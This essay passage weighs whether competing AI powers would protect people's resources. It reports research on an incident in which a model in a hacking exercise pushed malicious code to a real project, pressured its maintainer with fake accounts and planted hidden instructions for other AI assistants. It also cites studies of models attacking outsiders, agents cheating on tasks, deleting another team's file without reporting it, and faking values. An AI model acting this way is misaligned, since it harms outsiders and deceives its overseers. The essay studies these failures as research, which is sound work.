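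Penalties, which are among Ostrom's conditions, may not work for AI agents as they do for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that, in a game where players contribute to a common fund, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishing one another. Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game in which each agent received 20 tokens a round. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Both models are now old, and other reasoning models contributed considerably more than o1-mini.

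Agents may also act out a familiar story instead of responding to the incentives. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation whose instructions presented a commons under strain, although what one agent took had no effect on the others. Claude agents still limited what they took, some until they became insolvent. Good behaviour in a simulated fishery is therefore uncertain evidence of how AI systems would treat a real one.

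### What AI-run institutions would need

The fishing agents depend on the lake they share, whalers depended on whales, and the officials who ordered nuclear tests breathed the same air as everyone else. AI-run institutions, however, may not depend at all on the things people need.

A data centre needs electricity, cooling and fairly clean, dry air, but not crops, edible fish or oxygen, which slowly corrodes metal. If two AI powers cooled their machines with the same river, each would object if the other drained it or made it too warm, but neither would have a reason to object if the other made it unsafe to drink, provided the pollution didn't damage the pipes. The fourth premise would then hold for the amount of water but not for its quality.

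*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* takes this further, with stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one of them, automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and breathable air. One objection is that the companies' shareholders also have to breathe, so firms that really served them would stop before poisoning them, even if the firms were just as automated and efficient. This holds as long as owners can control their firms and act together. Otherwise, an owner who restrains one firm may still be unable to save the air, just as one caring fisher could cut the total only from 83 to 80.

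Data centres are still far from crowding people out. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, or a little under 3%. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also run ordinary websites, video and business software. Local shares can be much higher, as in Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

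American data centres use little water directly by national standards. They consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and American farms withdraw more than that for irrigation in four hours. Generating the data centres' electricity took about twelve times as much water as they used directly. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

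They need even less land. Meta's planned site in Louisiana covers about 9 square kilometres and should draw at least 2 gigawatts. At that power density, all the world's data centres in 2024 would have fitted into a few hundred square kilometres. Cropland covers about 16 million. Power stations, solar farms and mines would add to the area data centres need.

Growth is the main reason for concern. Data centres' electricity use would have to double about six times from its 2024 level to equal all the electricity the world used that year. That would take about 30 years at the projected pace, or about six years if AI powers could double their hardware and electricity supply every year.

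Some people already pay more because of data centres. PJM runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states. In 2024, the auction price it pays power plants to be available rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. The market's independent monitor blamed mainly data centres, and households pay part of the cost through their bills. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint and won a cap on the price, and the next two auctions both reached that cap. Customers got some relief because a governor needed their votes.

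*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions that the AI economy could avoid a conflict over such resources by operating entirely in space. That would leave people far more room, but an AI economy would probably have to grow very large on Earth before it could leave.

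## A rival built to act for people

An AI power would defend the things people need if it valued people for their own sake or was bound to represent them. Even a small weight, *w*, on the public's losses could lead it to stop a rival. It would also need the strength to hold the others back, because restraining only itself would achieve little.

### The chance that one rival cares

Having more AI powers makes it more likely that one of them cares about people, and also that one is badly misaligned. Suppose each power independently has a 20% chance of caring about people, a 20% chance of being hostile to them and a 60% chance of being indifferent.

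| | One power | Five powers | Ten powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some care, none are hostile | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Some are hostile, none care | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Some care and some are hostile | 0% | 42% | 79% |
| All are indifferent | 60% | 8% | 1% |

Going from one power to five barely raises the chance that people have a defender and no enemy, and going to ten halves it. The most likely result is a world with both a defender and an enemy, where people's safety depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. Human societies cope with violent criminals because most people help to contain them and no single criminal can do unlimited damage, but an AI power that could release an engineered plague might need to succeed only once.

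The chances are not really independent either, because developers who use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes. A better argument for having many powers is that if an early AI turns out to be hostile and the others can contain it, developers can learn from the failure before they build the next one.

### How present models treat outsiders

An accident provides some evidence on whether today's models give outsiders any weight. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

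Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm.

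Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

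With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

More information about the harm to an outsider therefore made no difference, as one would expect if *w* were zero. An explicit prohibition mostly worked. But the model may give people some weight and convince itself that no people are involved. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An AI guardian with this habit would be hard to detect because its explanations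 would sound responsible.

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that gave them opportunities to attack outsiders:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
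| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but their output also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5's output did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

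GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that holds back for practical reasons may attack once it is more capable. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

Models also differ widely on everyday work. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.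 Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from one developer can differ almost as much as models from different developers.

Cheating on a task mainly wrongs whoever set it, so these scores are indirect evidence of how an AI treats outsiders. Some cases do involve outsiders, such as one Faisal describes in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The low scores suggest that a developer can train an AI to respect limits, though a world with several suppliers would probably include some that hadn't managed it.

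### Giving an AI a public duty

Governments could build a defender themselves. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose that governments run AI systems with explicitly assigned values, such as transparency, equity and due process. These systems would check the AI systems of private companies and other branches of government, and be checked by them in turn. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software disadvantages some groups, and a court's AI might review whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think regulating without such systems is hopeless, and imagine a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading systems that collude in ways no person can follow.

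Evans and colleagues want AI agents to have roles like those in a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. They propose this partly because they doubt that people can correct billions of agents one by one. They also want people to keep some of the roles.

A labour department audits employers because a legislature created it, pays for it and answers to workers who vote. If firms employed hardly anybody and the legislature no longer needed voters, the department's AI might keep its assigned values but lose its budget, its access to company records or its power to impose fines. An AI auditor's computing power and updates would need the kind of protection Madison wanted for judges' pay.

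*Institutional AI* (2026) instead avoids relying on an agent's values, because a strategically capable agent could easily fake them. It proposes public documents that state what agents may not do, separate systems that detect violations and impose penalties, and a permanent log of every event for later disputes. In the AISI replay, a prohibition restrained Mythos 5 far better than facts about the victim did, which gives this approach some support. Rules are weaker against harms that nobody foresaw, such as a new industrial process that ruins drinking water. An auditor that cared about people would do better in those cases. Both designs need somebody willing to amend the rules and enforce the penalties on people's behalf.

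### Trustees for people without power

An AI could also act for particular people, as a lawyer or a trustee does. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes AI fiduciaries, personal systems that must serve their owners' interests. Each would search constantly for useful deals, negotiate them with other people's AI systems and help make sure the agreements are kept. They could also help different blocs of people agree quickly on how to share the cost of buying safety from an AI power.

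Easier bargaining helps only those who have something to offer. A trustee with resources of its own could do more. In the earlier example where A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 20 units, A and B can split the people's 5. If C is bound to defend people as it defends itself, the example in effect has three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units. Any two can win together and none can win alone, which makes all three essential. If A and B threatened the people's side, C could cede 10 of its own units to A, bringing A to exactly half, and people would keep all 5 of theirs.

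C might also hand over the people's 5 units first and add only 5 of its own. Ordinary law lets a beneficiary ask a court to remove an unfaithful trustee, but even that can be slow. The US government has held land and money in trust for individual Native Americans since 1887. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued the government in 1996 for failing to account for the money, and it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. Cobell had a vote, lawyers and an independent court, while the Marshall Islanders, whose trustee was also the United States, could only petition.

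People without power would have to rely on somebody else to correct their trustee. Indifferent AI powers would have no reason to help, and they might pay the trustee to neglect its duties. A second trustee of a different design could expose the first and would have a motive to intervene. But it would need enough strength to intervene, and both trustees might make the same compromises under the same pressure.

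A trustee could also lose its commitment to people without anyone corrupting it. If it replaced itself with a new model every six months, and each replacement had a 1% chance of losing that commitment, the commitment would have about a 37% chance of surviving 50 years. A faithful trustee would want outside checks on its successors and could set them up while it was still faithful.

One safeguard is to let people replace the trustee. They would keep a real stake, but rivals would have a reason to manipulate them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that if an AI defines its goals as whatever a certain person wants, others can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could defend themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but few would accept this. In the comments, Wei Dai adds that an AI that respects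 its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests, especially when hostile AIs can exploit those mistakes. Giving people the power to correct a trustee may therefore make it less able to compete.

### The price of caring

A caring power that spends resources on people has less to invest in its own growth. Suppose it gives up *c* in yearly growth compared with everyone else. If it starts with a share *s* of all resources, the others start out (1 − *s*)/*s* times as large, and that ratio grows by a factor of e^(*ct*) over *t* years. Its share is then

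1/(1 + ((1 − *s*)/*s*)e^(*ct*))

The table gives its share after a century:

| Yearly growth given up | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 48% | 89% |
| 1% | 4% | 27% | 77% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6% |

A small sacrifice can lead to a large loss of share in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a power starts with half of everything and diverts 1% of its investment to people. If its rivals grow by 3% a year, *c* is about 0.03%, and the power still has 49% after a century. If its rivals double in size every year, *c* is about 0.7%, and its share falls to a third over the same period.

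One argument holds that competition selects against powers that care about people. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that natural selection would apply to AI systems because they vary, pass traits on to their successors and spread at different rates. Companies and armies under pressure would keep choosing whichever systems helped them win, so selfish traits would spread. An AI's values could also drift as it learned from others, and most random changes to its concern for people would weaken that concern.

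The formula assumes that the resources a power uses on people grow in proportion to its size, but the amount needed to feed them may stay fixed. Suppose two AI powers each have 1,000 units that earn 10% a year, and one of them uses 10 units a year to support people. That is 1% of its resources at first, but the fraction shrinks as the power grows. The return on 100 units covers the support indefinitely, so the other 900 can grow at the full 10%. This power's share of the combined resources falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there.

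A caring power has to protect people as well as feed them. Protection costs more as rivals grow, because the power has to match the weapons, hackers and lawyers those rivals could use against people. Supporting people would also cost more if they expected their living standards to keep pace with the economy, or if rivals bid up the price of land and energy.

### Keeping up with rivals that do not care

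Christiano's essay gives the best-known reason to think that good values need not be a handicap. He imagines a world in which people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one. If the AI makes money by running factories, an AI that serves people can run the same kind of factories and keep the profits for them. If the assumption is true, people can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence and can decide later how to use it.

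A caring power could therefore postpone much of its generosity until the competition eased, spending only what people needed in the meantime and reinvesting the rest as ruthlessly as any rival. But after a century of acting exactly like its rivals, it might have drifted away from caring about people.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several apply especially to a guardian of people. Human bodies are fragile, so an opponent can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on. Machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so a guardian can also make similar threats against them. A power with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, but a power that cared about the world could not credibly make the same threat. A guardian that objected to lying or exploitation would also have to give up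 other methods.

Christiano expects some of these handicaps to cause only a one-time loss of influence. If an AI with 1% of resources puts everything into long-term influence while people put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. The majority could win some of that back, for example by taxing savings. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. Dai objected that even a single loss of this kind could waste much of the future's potential value. Another commenter wondered how people would come to hold 99% of resources, since unaligned systems would probably hold most of them in a world that failed to align its AI.

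A caring power couldn't copy some rivals without destroying what it meant to protect. Powers that want resources for some other purpose, good or bad, have a reason to avoid waste, and they can agree to stop an arms race that leaves them all worse off. But a power that values growth for its own sake might burn through a forest or a coalfield just to expand slightly faster, and an agreement to slow down would give it nothing it wanted.

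A power built to act for people could grow richer even as its share of total wealth shrinks. If its rivals grow by 10% a year and it grows by 5%, its share falls from half to under 1% in a century, but it ends up about 148 times as rich as it was. That could support everyone alive today very comfortably, as long as a small power could afford to defend what it had. If attack were easier than defence, its rivals could take everything, and its greater wealth would give them more reason to try.

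Caring powers would do best to act while they were strong. Christiano notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's methods, because it can stop the minority from using them. It could also make every power contribute to people's upkeep, so that caring powers no longer grew more slowly than the rest. A group of caring powers that started with 90% of all resources would keep its majority for about 44 years if it gave up 5% in yearly growth, or about 220 years if it gave up 1%. But to find and stop every power that tried to grow faster by neglecting people, the group would need extensive surveillance and overwhelming force, and people would have little protection if it later stopped caring about them.
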